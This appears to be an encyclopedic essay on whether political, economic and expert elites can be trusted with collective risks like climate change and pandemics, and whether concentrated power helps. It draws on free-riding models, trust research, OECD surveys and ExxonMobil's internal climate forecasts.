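# Can elites be trusted with collective risks, and does meeting them require concentrated power?

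## Collective risks, elites and concentrated power: what the dispute is about

Climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI endanger nearly everyone, and a fairly small number of people (heads of government, senior officials, the owners and managers of large firms) hold most of the power to reduce these dangers. Political theorists, economists and campaigners disagree about what follows from that. Some argue that these people were warned and did not act, so nobody should give them more power. Others argue that they failed to act because too many governments, parties, courts and interest groups shared the power to decide, and that this power should be more concentrated.

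In *The Failure of Global Elites*, the writer Richard Heinberg (2022) argues that political and corporate elites in the 1970s "had all the information they needed" to set the world on a stable course. Someone who wants stronger authority could accept all of this. The two sides mostly agree that elites failed, but disagree about whether they lacked the will or the ability to act. The cause may well differ from one danger to the next.

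### Why collective risks go unmet

A collective risk is a danger shared by many people or states that no one of them can remove alone, such as a river that floods two towns. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) says that protection against such a danger depends on individual investments, and that a shortfall hurts everyone, including those who invested. The largest collective risks are global catastrophic risks, which threaten death or destruction worldwide, and the most extreme of these are existential risks. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has defined both since December 2022. It limits existential risk to human extinction, and its examples of the wider class of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and sudden changes to the climate.

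The risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the line between catastrophic and existential risk is hazy, since nobody understands societies well enough to say which catastrophes would go on to threaten human survival. Calling a risk existential still has political weight, because a government that fears extinction can justify stronger measures than one that fears a recession.

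People may leave a shared danger alone even if they all want it gone, because each does better by not paying to reduce it. Suppose ten states share a danger. Each can pay 4 to reduce it a little, and each such reduction is worth 1 to every state, including the one that pays. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and comes out 6 ahead. But a state's own payment brings it back only 1, so it loses 3 by paying, however many of the others pay. If the other nine pay and it does not, it gets 9 instead of 6. So no state pays, and all ten get nothing. Enjoying the benefit of others' efforts against a shared risk without paying one's share is called free riding.

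A penalty of more than 3 for not paying makes paying the better choice, and every state gets its 6. This is a real argument for authority, and much of the case for concentrated power builds on it. But it leaves open who sets the penalty, which works only if the enforcer wants to reduce the danger. A ruler who makes money from whatever causes the danger could charge 4 but would have a good reason to charge nothing.

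In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out a more realistic version for climate change. In his model, the first emission cuts are cheap and later ones cost more, so each country makes cuts for its own sake until a further cut would cost more than the damage it avoids at home. A country's carbon price then equals its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. If a tonne does $50 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy will spend up to $5 to avoid emitting it. With ten equal countries, emission cuts and carbon prices reach only 10% of the efficient level. With countries of their actual sizes, the figure is about 12%.

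No world government exists to impose the missing penalty, and under international law a treaty binds only those who consent to it. Nordhaus adds that the living free ride on their descendants, who will suffer much of the damage and cannot take part in the talks. Countries could impose a penalty without a world ruler, though. Nordhaus proposes a club of countries that price carbon and put a tariff on imports from those that do not. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimates that such a club could achieve 33–68% of what globally optimal carbon pricing would, compared with 3.4% for optimal carbon border taxes added to existing tariffs but not used as a threat.

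The results of experiments with real people are less bleak than the ten-state example, but still discouraging. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original game. Six players each started with €40 and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them. If they failed, each risked losing whatever money they had kept. When that risk was 90%, a player who kept everything in a failing group would end with €4 on average, compared with €20 for a player in a group that split the cost evenly. Unlike the ten states, these players therefore had a selfish reason to pay if they thought the others would, but only about half the groups reached the target.

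Wang and colleagues ran a similar game with 351 students in Kunming, China, and varied the size of the groups. A little over half of the three-person groups succeeded, compared with about a third of the seven-person groups and around a tenth of the eleven-person groups. When players could answer a few yes/no questions between rounds about their mood and expectations, and see how others had answered, the rates rose to over 90%, 60% and about 20%. This limited communication helped a good deal, without any authority over the players. But success still fell steeply as groups grew, and climate talks involve nearly two hundred states.

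In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) raise a serious objection to the whole free-riding account. They reviewed the evidence for it in climate politics and found that evidence weak relative to the theory's influence. They think the main obstacle is distributive conflict between groups that would win and groups that would lose from climate policy. According to a published comment by Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Aklin and Mildenberger take free-riding models to imply that countries match one another's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement. Nordhaus's model doesn't predict total inaction, since its countries cut emissions a little on their own, so a country that acts alone is only weak evidence against free riding.

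Still, the objection matters a lot here, because the ten-state example treats a state as a single person who pays 4 and gets back 1, while in a real state some people pay and others benefit. Nordhaus acknowledges that his analysis ignores "partisan, ideological, myopic" behaviour, which is what those who blame elites are complaining about. If a government fails to act because a mining company has friends in the cabinet, a penalty on that government may help, but giving the cabinet more power at home probably will not.

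### Who counts as an elite

From here on, "elite" means a small, unrepresentative group with far more than an equal share of decision-making power. This definition draws on two others, which differ in places.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, as Cremer and Kemp report her definition, calls a group an elite if it has been given decision-making powers and random selection from the wider population would be unlikely to produce it. An elected parliament full of lawyers is an elite in this sense, and Landemore describes representative democracy, as commonly understood, as rule by elected elites. By contrast, the sociologist C. Wright Mills, in *The Power Elite*, defines the power elite as those whose positions let them make decisions with major consequences, whoever they are and however they got there.

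A citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen by lot, shows the difference. If it had the final say over a carbon tax, its members would hold the kind of pivotal position Mills had in mind, but they would not be an elite by Landemore's test. Mills also argues that when people in such positions fail to decide, that failure "is itself an act", and often a more consequential one than the decisions they do make. By this reasoning, a leader who has the power to reduce a danger but does nothing has still acted.

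Advisers are a borderline case of an elite because they influence decisions but don't make them. Cremer and Kemp call their own field, the academic study of existential risk, elitist. They anticipate the objection that scholars only write papers, and answer that these scholars are deliberately gaining influence over governments and the United Nations, that most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires pay for much of the research. It seems reasonable to count advisers as an elite only when those in office regularly do what they recommend.

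Elites can be grouped by the source of their power. Political elites hold public office. Economic elites control large firms and fortunes, while expert elites have authority because others defer to their knowledge. Technological elites run the companies and laboratories that decide which powerful technologies to build. One person can belong to several groups. For example, a billionaire might own an AI company and advise a president. But elites do not have a single interest, and a recent American case shows how much their interests can differ.

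In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health. This "endangerment finding" underpinned federal limits on emissions for more than 15 years, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* The Trump administration repealed it in February 2026 and immediately dropped all greenhouse gas limits on cars and trucks, according to PBS's *Trump rolls back landmark policy regulating greenhouse emissions*. A political elite had overridden the country's most prestigious expert body, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which had concluded that the science had grown stronger since 2009, as E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reported. The administration also had its own experts. Scientific American describes an Energy Department report by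 longtime critics of climate science, parts of which the department's internal reviewers had found "misleading".

Business was split too. Michigan Public (2026) reported that car makers were broadly enthusiastic about weaker rules on electric vehicles, but the parts suppliers' trade group asked the EPA to keep greenhouse gas rules in place. The suppliers wanted stability to compete in the global market for electric cars. Even the car makers disliked having the rules change back and forth, because they plan their models years ahead. Anyone who says that "elites" blocked climate policy in this case has to specify which ones, and so does anyone who proposes giving elites more power.

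### What concentrated power is, and what it is not

Power is concentrated when a few people hold authority and few others can block, review or remove them. It can be more or less concentrated, and a government can concentrate power over some subjects while dividing it over others. People on both sides of the dispute often confuse concentrated power with several other things.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example by collecting taxes, inspecting factories and vaccinating people. Denmark has high state capacity along with free elections and coalition governments. A dictator with no rivals may still be unable to collect taxes outside the capital. A country that fails to enforce its pollution laws may need more inspectors rather than a stronger president.

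Emergency powers are additional legal powers that a government may use for a limited time against a declared danger. Cremer and Kemp say these powers have a conservative purpose, which is to protect existing institutions through a period of tumult. But they think governments often abuse them to change those institutions permanently. Emergency powers concentrate authority while they are in force, and whether that concentration lasts depends on whether anybody can end them.

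Authoritarian rule is government by rulers the public cannot remove in free elections. It nearly always involves concentrated power, but democracies concentrate power too. The clearest example is the US president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp describe this arrangement as profoundly autocratic and say it grew out of the fear of sudden war. Voters can dismiss a president after four years, but this does little to constrain a launch that takes minutes.

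Under epistocracy, political power depends on knowledge, but it need not be held by only a few people. A country that gave the vote to everyone who passed an easy exam might have millions of rulers. World government places authority at the global level, but a world federation could have courts, elections and a weak executive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose proposals Cremer and Kemp criticise, uses the broader term "global governance" to cover a world government, a dominant state, or very robust cooperation between states. The last of these has no single head.

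Some institutions, such as independent central banks, are hard to place in this dispute. A small committee sets interest rates, and in most rich democracies ministers cannot overrule it or dismiss its members over a decision they dislike. The committee's power is clearly concentrated, but it covers a narrow field, and the legislature that wrote the bank's mandate can rewrite it. Advocates of an independent climate authority sometimes cite this model, but the comparison is imperfect because a climate authority would have to choose which industries shrink and who pays, and there is less agreement on those choices than on keeping inflation low.

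Power in a wartime cabinet can be less concentrated than the cabinet's size suggests. Winston Churchill's war cabinet had five members when he formed it in May 1940, and Britain held no general election until 1945. Few people could block the cabinet's day-to-day decisions, but Parliament kept sitting and MPs could still remove it. A revolt in the House of Commons had brought down Churchill's predecessor, Neville Chamberlain, in May 1940, and Churchill himself had to defeat a motion of censure in July 1942. Power was therefore much less concentrated than in a dictatorship run by the same number of people.

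The EPA, by contrast, has less power than it appears to have on paper. Under the Clean Air Act, regulation depends on whether a pollutant endangers the public in the "judgment" of one official, the agency's Administrator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). But the president picks that official, and the courts can overrule the agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court narrowed what the agency could demand of power plants. Yet in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), it had ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants and directed the EPA to decide whether they were dangerous, which led to the 2009 finding that they were. People who want to free regulators from judges tend to overlook cases like this, in which a court pushed a regulator to act.

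Changes of president, not courts, caused most of the reversals. The EPA limited emissions from power plants in 2015, replaced those limits during Donald Trump's first term, and wrote another set under Joe Biden in 2024, according to Brookings' *Trump is dismantling climate rules. Industry is worried*. A more powerful EPA would still have changed its rules with each new president, and perhaps faster.

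### Three different remedies

Giving someone more power to deal with a collective risk can mean at least three things, and a decisive objection to one may barely apply to another.

The most literal way to concentrate power is to give more of it to the people who already have it. This makes sense if they wanted to act and could not, which is plausible when the obstacle is abroad. A prime minister who wants to cut emissions, for example, cannot make other countries follow. Giving them more power makes much less sense when the obstacle is at home and those in charge benefit from it. Cremer and Kemp observe that the main creators of the worst technological hazards, including powerful states, military industries and large technology firms, often also control the means of surveillance. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Democratising Risk*, they say outright that elites are contributing to existential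 risk. The complaint that elites ignored the warnings they were given is an objection to this remedy.

Another version would give power to different people, either experts or a vanguard, a committed minority that claims to act for everyone else. Some eco-authoritarian writers, who hold that protecting the environment requires government less bound by elections, rights or consent, have wanted something like this. The complaint about past elites would not apply to these new ones, but somebody has to choose the experts, and the Energy Department's report shows that a government can find credentialed people to support what it already plans to do. Today's elites would also have to give up power, and a country able to make them do so might not need a vanguard.

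The mildest version keeps elections, rights and courts but removes some veto points, the places in a political system where one actor can stop a decision. In 1992, for example, the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy, which needed the consent of every member state and never passed. In 2003 the European Union instead adopted a carbon market, under rules that let a large majority of states outvote the rest.

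Removing vetoes lets a government pass a carbon tax quickly, but it also lets the next majority repeal the tax quickly, and firms deciding whether to build a battery plant will take that into account. Removing vetoes is also the remedy that people who distrust elites have least reason to reject, provided voters can still throw the government out.

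## What makes an elite trustworthy

Each of these remedies gives somebody power that others will find harder to block, so a lot depends on how that person uses it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks governments are wrong to aim for more public trust, which is how politicians often approach the problem.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make it sensible to trust someone, and people sometimes trust those who lack them. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings and would have been better off trusting him less. She wants people to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

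O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. So someone might reasonably trust a health ministry to test a vaccine without trusting it to decide how long schools should stay closed.

The political scientist Russell Hardin describes trust as "encapsulated interest" in a passage from his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which the research project InterPARES Trust quotes. In his account, we trust people because they want their relationship with us to continue, which gives them a selfish reason to take our interests seriously. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers, for example, has such a reason not to cheat them.

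Having power over someone is different from trusting them. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell 2004) repeats Hardin's example of one person holding a gun to another's head. The gunman can predict what the victim will do without trusting the victim. Similarly, a large enough fine can make a factory owner cut pollution whether or not anyone trusts the owner, but people still have to trust whoever imposes the fine.

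Hardin's account has difficulty with dangers that develop slowly. Today's ministers have no continuing relationship with the people who will live with the climate of 2090, so they have no interest of this kind in treating those people well. Some ministers will care about them anyway. Critics of Hardin argue that a lot of trustworthy behaviour comes from moral character, and this seems right, since many people keep promises they could break without punishment. But voters can't easily observe a politician's character, though they can often find out what the politician stands to gain.

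### Four conditions for a trustworthy steward

A steward is someone who holds power on behalf of others. These accounts suggest that nobody should give a steward much power unless the steward is competent, has interests that match the public's, is honest about risk, and can be removed.

Competence means understanding the danger and being able to carry out a response. The political scientist Levi (2022) argues in *Trustworthy Government* that people comply willingly only with a government that has demonstrated competence and whose leaders are committed to the collective good.

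A steward's interests match the public's when the steward gains if the danger shrinks and loses if it grows. But a steward may serve only part of the public. The philosopher Annette Baier, in her Tanner Lectures, points out that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy towards one another. A loyal cabinet, or a board that is honest with its shareholders, can likewise do great harm to outsiders. The law of private trusts, under which a trustee manages property for someone else, has traditionally been very strict about conflicts of interest. American courts would let the beneficiary undo a deal in which the trustee had a personal stake, even if the deal had made the beneficiary money. Few governments hold ministers to a comparable standard.

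Honesty about risk includes admitting uncertainty and passing on bad news. A steward can mislead people by exaggerating a danger to gain powers or by playing it down to avoid costs, as fossil-fuel companies did with global warming. Honesty matters most for dangers that few people can assess for themselves, such as the chance that a laboratory will leak a dangerous virus.

Removability means that somebody else can take the power away. It matters because the other three conditions are hard to verify. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge has put online, O'Neill says the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, because all guarantees are incomplete. People therefore need a way to remove a steward who turns out to be bad. Hardin (2002), in *Liberal distrust*, argues that liberalism began in distrust and that the main purpose of the American constitution was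 to restrict government. In the introduction to a book on democracy and trust, the political theorist Mark Warren observes that more democracy has meant more oversight of authorities and less trust in them.

Removability is a feature of the post rather than the person, and a wise and honest ruler might hold a post for life. But it can also improve the match of interests, because officials who want to keep their jobs have a reason to serve whoever can dismiss them. Those people are today's voters, who may care more about fuel prices than about the climate in 2090, so removability may do little for future generations.

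### When it pays to give a steward discretion

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The public (the principal) gives a task to an official (the agent), who may want something else and usually knows more about what is going on. The legal scholar Sitkoff (2004) analyses private trusts this way in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to let a minister act against some danger without asking parliament each time. If the minister's interests match the public's, this discretion leaves the public 5 units better off than the ordinary rules would. If they don't, the minister uses the power for something else, such as protecting a friend's industry, and the public ends up 20 units worse off. If the probability of a match is *p*, the expected benefit is 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. Giving discretion to a minister with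 a 70% chance of being on the public's side would leave the public 2.5 units worse off on average.

Suppose a court can review the minister's decisions and cancel the worst of them, which halves the possible loss to 10. The threshold falls to two thirds, so the same 70% minister is now worth having, though only just, with an expected benefit of 0.5.

The threshold equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Much of the argument over concentrated power is about how checks change that ratio. If the court's delays also halved the gain, to 2.5, the threshold would go back up to 80%, and the review would not have lowered it at all. People who want stronger authority tend to think that checks mostly destroy the gains from acting quickly, while people who distrust elites tend to think that checks mostly prevent abuse. Either group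 could be right about a particular check.

If fast action in an emergency is worth 20 instead of 5, a steward without oversight needs only a 50% chance of a match. But emergency powers can also do more damage in the wrong hands, and if the possible loss rises to 80, the threshold returns to 80%.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a bad steward does four times as much harm as a good one does good. That assumption is plausible if a misused power is hard to take back, but less so in the early weeks of an epidemic. The example also leaves out competence. If a minister has a 90% chance of being competent and, independently, an 85% chance of having the right interests, the chance of both is about 77%.

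### What officials say stops them

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports on interviews conducted between late 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who had roles in AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes each and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing arrangements dealt with them, and what stood in the way of doing better.

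The interviewees were mostly gloomy about existing arrangements. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". In late 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its homeland security only after the attacks of September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

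One of the reasons they gave for this was short-term incentives. A civil servant at an international body said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to mandates from member states, the daily news cycle and rival agencies competing for budgets, and have little reason to look at risk. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable.

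Another reason was lack of attention. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The subject also sounds strange to many officials. One interviewee avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risk" because it scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped to raise the subject with a four-star general one day without looking like "a doomsday prepper".

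Interviewees also blamed competition between states. The UN health official said a government whose country produces something vital in a crisis will put its own citizens first, because they would punish it otherwise. The director of an NGO said a country that tightens its safeguards may just drive businesses elsewhere.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Competition between states is a free-riding problem that an authority above them, or a good enough agreement, might solve. Short-term incentives are a problem of mismatched interests, and more power would not fix them, because an official's career could still depend on this year's headlines. A few dedicated staff may be enough to fix a lack of attention. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to make a small change to the wording of a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research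 on one of these risks. By the interviewee's account, the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it. This suggests that officials can do more with their existing powers than they often suppose. It also raises a concern about oversight, because an unelected adviser and an unelected aide redirected public money.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited people through trusted contacts and then through those people's contacts. Nathan and Hyams don't claim that the results hold for policymakers in general. Officials also have an obvious motive for blaming the system they work in. The interviewees identified no new obstacles at the level of individuals, and reforms such as a commissioner for future generations didn't naturally come up in the interviews. The interviewees were more hopeful about change outside government. They may be right, but such change would also leave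 their own institutions alone.

### How far the public trusts scientists and governments

Public trust in scientists is moderately high. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust, measured with twelve questions, averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had a low average. People rated scientists highest on competence (4.02) and lower on integrity (3.58), good intentions (3.55) and openness to other views (3.33). Only 11% thought that most scientists are dishonest, but only 42% thought that scientists pay attention to what others think.

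The survey was online, so it probably missed many poorer and less educated people in countries where fewer people use the internet. Statistical checks also suggest that people in different countries understood the questions slightly differently, so small differences between countries mean little. The overall result is still strong evidence against the idea that the public has lost faith in scientists.

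Governments do worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 33 of its members in 2025. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. More people trusted the armed forces (66%), the police (63%), the courts (54%) and the civil service (45%). The United States didn't take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports a separate poll with the same question, in which 27% said they trusted the federal government.

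The OECD also asked what people expect their governments to do. The first five answers below come from *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), another chapter of the survey report. The two on removability come from *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), the OECD press release that announced the report. The survey did not use the four conditions, so its questions match them only loosely, especially for honesty.

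| Condition | What people believe | Share who believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Institutions are ready to protect lives in a large emergency | 51% |
| Competence | The country will cut greenhouse gas emissions within ten years | 38% |
| Matching interests | Government balances the interests of current and future generations | 34% |
| Matching interests | Government would refuse a corporation's demand for a harmful policy | 32% |
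| Honesty about risk | Government decisions draw on the best available evidence | 42% |
| Removability | Voting influences what government does | 68% |
| Removability | People like them have a say in what government does | 31% |

People in these countries seem to doubt their governments' motives more than their ability to handle a sudden disaster. Most think their votes matter, but far fewer think anyone listens to them between elections.

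Some of these beliefs are more strongly linked to trust than others. The OECD finds that people who are especially confident that government uses evidence are 6.0 percentage points more likely to trust it than otherwise similar people. The difference is 4.2 points for confidence that government treats future generations fairly, and only about 2 for confidence about emergencies. The OECD also reports a 47-point gap in trust between people who feel they have a say and people who don't, but this gap is not adjusted for other differences between the two groups. For example, people whose party is in power are likely both to feel heard and to trust the government.

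Even the adjusted figures don't show what causes what. The same people answered all the questions at the same time, and someone who likes the government will probably rate it generously on everything. Most of the national surveys also used online samples matched to the population by quota rather than drawn at random. New Zealand's had 2,004 respondents, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026).

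### Whether trust helped in the pandemic

If low trust makes collective risks worse, countries with more trust should have handled Covid-19 better. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues tested this in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), using data from 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated each country's infection rate, adjusted it for things governments can't easily change, such as altitude and season, and compared it with 28 indicators of preparedness, health care, government and society.

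Countries with more trust had fewer infections, but those that scored well on the standard indices of pandemic preparedness did not. If the link with trust were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Neither kind of trust had a clear link with the share of infected people who died. This makes sense if trust works by changing how people behave, since behaviour affects who catches the virus more than it affects how well hospitals treat them. Middle-income and rich countries with more trust also vaccinated more people.

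Trust in other people mattered much more than trust in government. People may be more willing to do their part, here by staying at home, if they expect others to do theirs, as in the climate-fund games.

These estimates rest on a big assumption, though, because Bollyky and colleagues compared whole countries, not individuals, and say that their study was not designed to find causes. They tested the 28 indicators one at a time, and low trust in other people was strongly correlated with income inequality and government corruption. Corruption might therefore cause both the distrust and some of the infections. Trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation in infection rates and trust in other people for 16.5%, while 60.6% remained unexplained.

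### Whether low trust is the problem

Some people conclude that distrust is itself a danger. Levi argues that a government without public confidence faces widespread noncompliance, as happened with Covid safety rules in some groups. A good vaccine does little for people who refuse it, even if their reasons are bad.

But distrust can also be warranted. If a government hides a leak at a nuclear plant, people nearby who trust it will stay at home and breathe the fallout, while those who distrust it may leave in time. Cologna and colleagues give a real example. Scientists have experimented on non-white people in violation of ethical rules, and some of the affected populations are now less willing to take part in research.

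Survey evidence suggests that much distrust is linked to how people think governments behave. In the OECD survey, only 28% of people who named corruption as one of their country's three biggest problems trusted the national government, compared with 54% of those who named environmental issues. The link remained after the OECD allowed for differences in income, voting and country. However, these answers reflect people's opinions about corruption. The OECD says in the foreword that the survey captures how people see government action compared with what they expected, which is different from measuring performance.

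Greece shows how hard it can be to tell earned distrust from mistaken distrust. Trust in the government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to ot.gr (2026), a Greek news site. Yet the economy had been growing faster than the euro area average, and unemployment had fallen from 16% in 2020 to 8.5%. The OECD suggests that trust may lag behind real improvements, especially after a crisis as deep as Greece's in the 2010s. If so, some of the distrust was out of date. But Greeks may also have distrusted the government for reasons that a stronger economy would not address. In early 2025, huge crowds protested over a 2023 rail crash that killed 57 people, and many of them accused the government of a cover-up.

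The two diagnoses lead to different advice. If distrust is the main problem, governments should communicate better, and Bollyky and colleagues recommend spending more on risk communication and work with local communities. If untrustworthy conduct is the main problem, better communication could make things worse by persuading people to trust a government that will let them down. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and auditing, points out that misplaced trust is useful mainly to people who want to dupe others, and argues that good audits can support trust by giving people evidence about who deserves it. This seems the safer approach, because an audit helps people whether its findings are good or bad. But audits can also be badly designed. In Times Higher Education's interview *Onora O’Neill*, O'Neill said that the accountability systems of the past 40 years had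 not always been built very intelligently.

The claim that low trust is the problem looks half right. Distrust probably makes some measures fail, but that is a reason for leaders to become more trustworthy, not for the public to trust them until they are.

### Whether trust in scientists carries over to politicians

Politicians facing a collective risk often say that they are following the science, but this may not earn them the trust that people place in scientists. People trust scientists more than governments, and Cologna and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two kinds of trust across countries when they compared their results with an earlier survey of trust in national governments. The correlation was 0.138, which means that differences in one account for about 2% of the differences in the other. Given the uncertainty, the true correlation could be anything from slightly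 negative to moderately positive. In some of the countries that people see as more corrupt, governments ranked far below scientists.

This comparison gives politicians little reason to expect more trust in countries that respect science, though within a country, people who trust scientists may also be more willing to trust ministers. Trust may not even carry over from one kind of scientist to another. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier research for assuming that all scientific occupations are the same. An epidemiologist may be well placed to say how a virus spreads but have no special standing on whether to close schools.

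People have good reasons to keep the two kinds of trust separate. A scientist who says that emissions are warming the planet is making a claim that other scientists can check. A minister who responds by taxing petrol and exempting aviation has also decided who will pay, which the science doesn't settle. Someone can accept everything the scientist says and still suspect the minister of favouring friends in the airline business.

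The public seems willing to give scientists a larger part in such decisions. Only 21% of people in the 68-country survey disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. But in the *Lancet* study, trust in government was significantly linked to infection rates, and trust in science was not. One possible reason is that governments set the rules during the pandemic, so people who trusted scientists still had to decide whether to trust the government.

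## The argument that elites were warned and failed to act

Some distrust of governments rests on a specific complaint, which is that leaders knew about a danger and let it grow. Climate change is the usual example. Heinberg dates the complaint to the 1970s, but the case is stronger from the late 1980s onwards, when the warnings became public and official. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

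1. Scientists warned elites about climate change.
2. Elites understood the warnings.
3. They had the power to act.
4. They did not act adequately.
5. They failed because action was against their interests, and not because they were incapable of it.

People who make this argument conclude that nobody should give these elites more power. Supporters of stronger authority mostly dispute the third and fifth premises.

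### What elites were told and what they understood

In June 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto described the dangers of climate change as "second only to a global nuclear war", a phrase Luke Kemp (2023) quotes in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*. That year the UN General Assembly took up the subject, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. George H. W. Bush, campaigning for the US presidency, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cites historical accounts in which influential politicians, industrialists and scientists already agreed by the late 1980s that the problem was real and needed action.

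In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet. It expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C, and calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would take immediate cuts of more than 60%. But it also said that the warming so far might be natural, and that a clear human signal in the temperature record was unlikely to appear for a decade or more. A cautious minister could therefore reasonably ask for better evidence in 1990. That excuse had mostly gone by 2001, when the panel's third report concluded that there was at least a two-in-three chance that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

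Some of the companies with the most to lose had the same information. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviews 32 internal documents that Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil produced between 1977 and 2002, and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these documents contained a total of 16 temperature forecasts, along with the greenhouse gas levels they were based on. Twelve of the 16 forecasts came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with outside researchers.

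Supran and his co-authors compared the warming per decade that these forecasts predicted with the warming observed. They also compared the predicted and observed warming per unit of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases, because a good model can give a bad forecast if its assumptions about future emissions are wrong. They counted a forecast as accurate if it matched the observations within the uncertainties. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts met this standard. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matches the forecasts that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007.

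A forecast with wide error margins passes this test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score", which compares a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast would score 100%. The company's forecasts averaged 67–75%, about the same as the independent models. Its scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years.

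Two of the three authors have given expert help in climate lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them. This is a reason to be careful with what they say about ExxonMobil's motives, but less reason to doubt the arithmetic, which anyone with the documents can repeat. It is also hard to explain away the fact that the company publicly overemphasised uncertainties and disparaged climate models while its own models were doing well.

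Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and the company knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, so any government could have learned the same things from its own experts. But some politicians may have believed the public campaign of doubt, which complicates the claim that elites understood the danger. A senator who said in 1997 that the science was unsettled might have been lying, or might have been fooled by the campaign. Elites as a group seem to have understood the danger by the 1990s, though not every powerful person necessarily did.

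### What three decades of promises achieved

Stoddard and colleagues estimate that global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, not counting deforestation, were 60% higher in 2018 than in 1990. By their count, people released more fossil carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion).

Fossil emissions have risen since then. They grew by 1.2% in 2025, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the standard annual estimate. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, which would still be about two thirds above 1990. The projection ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not fall at all. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the projected fall largely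 to the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other land-use changes, will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, because peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have increased during a strong El Niño.

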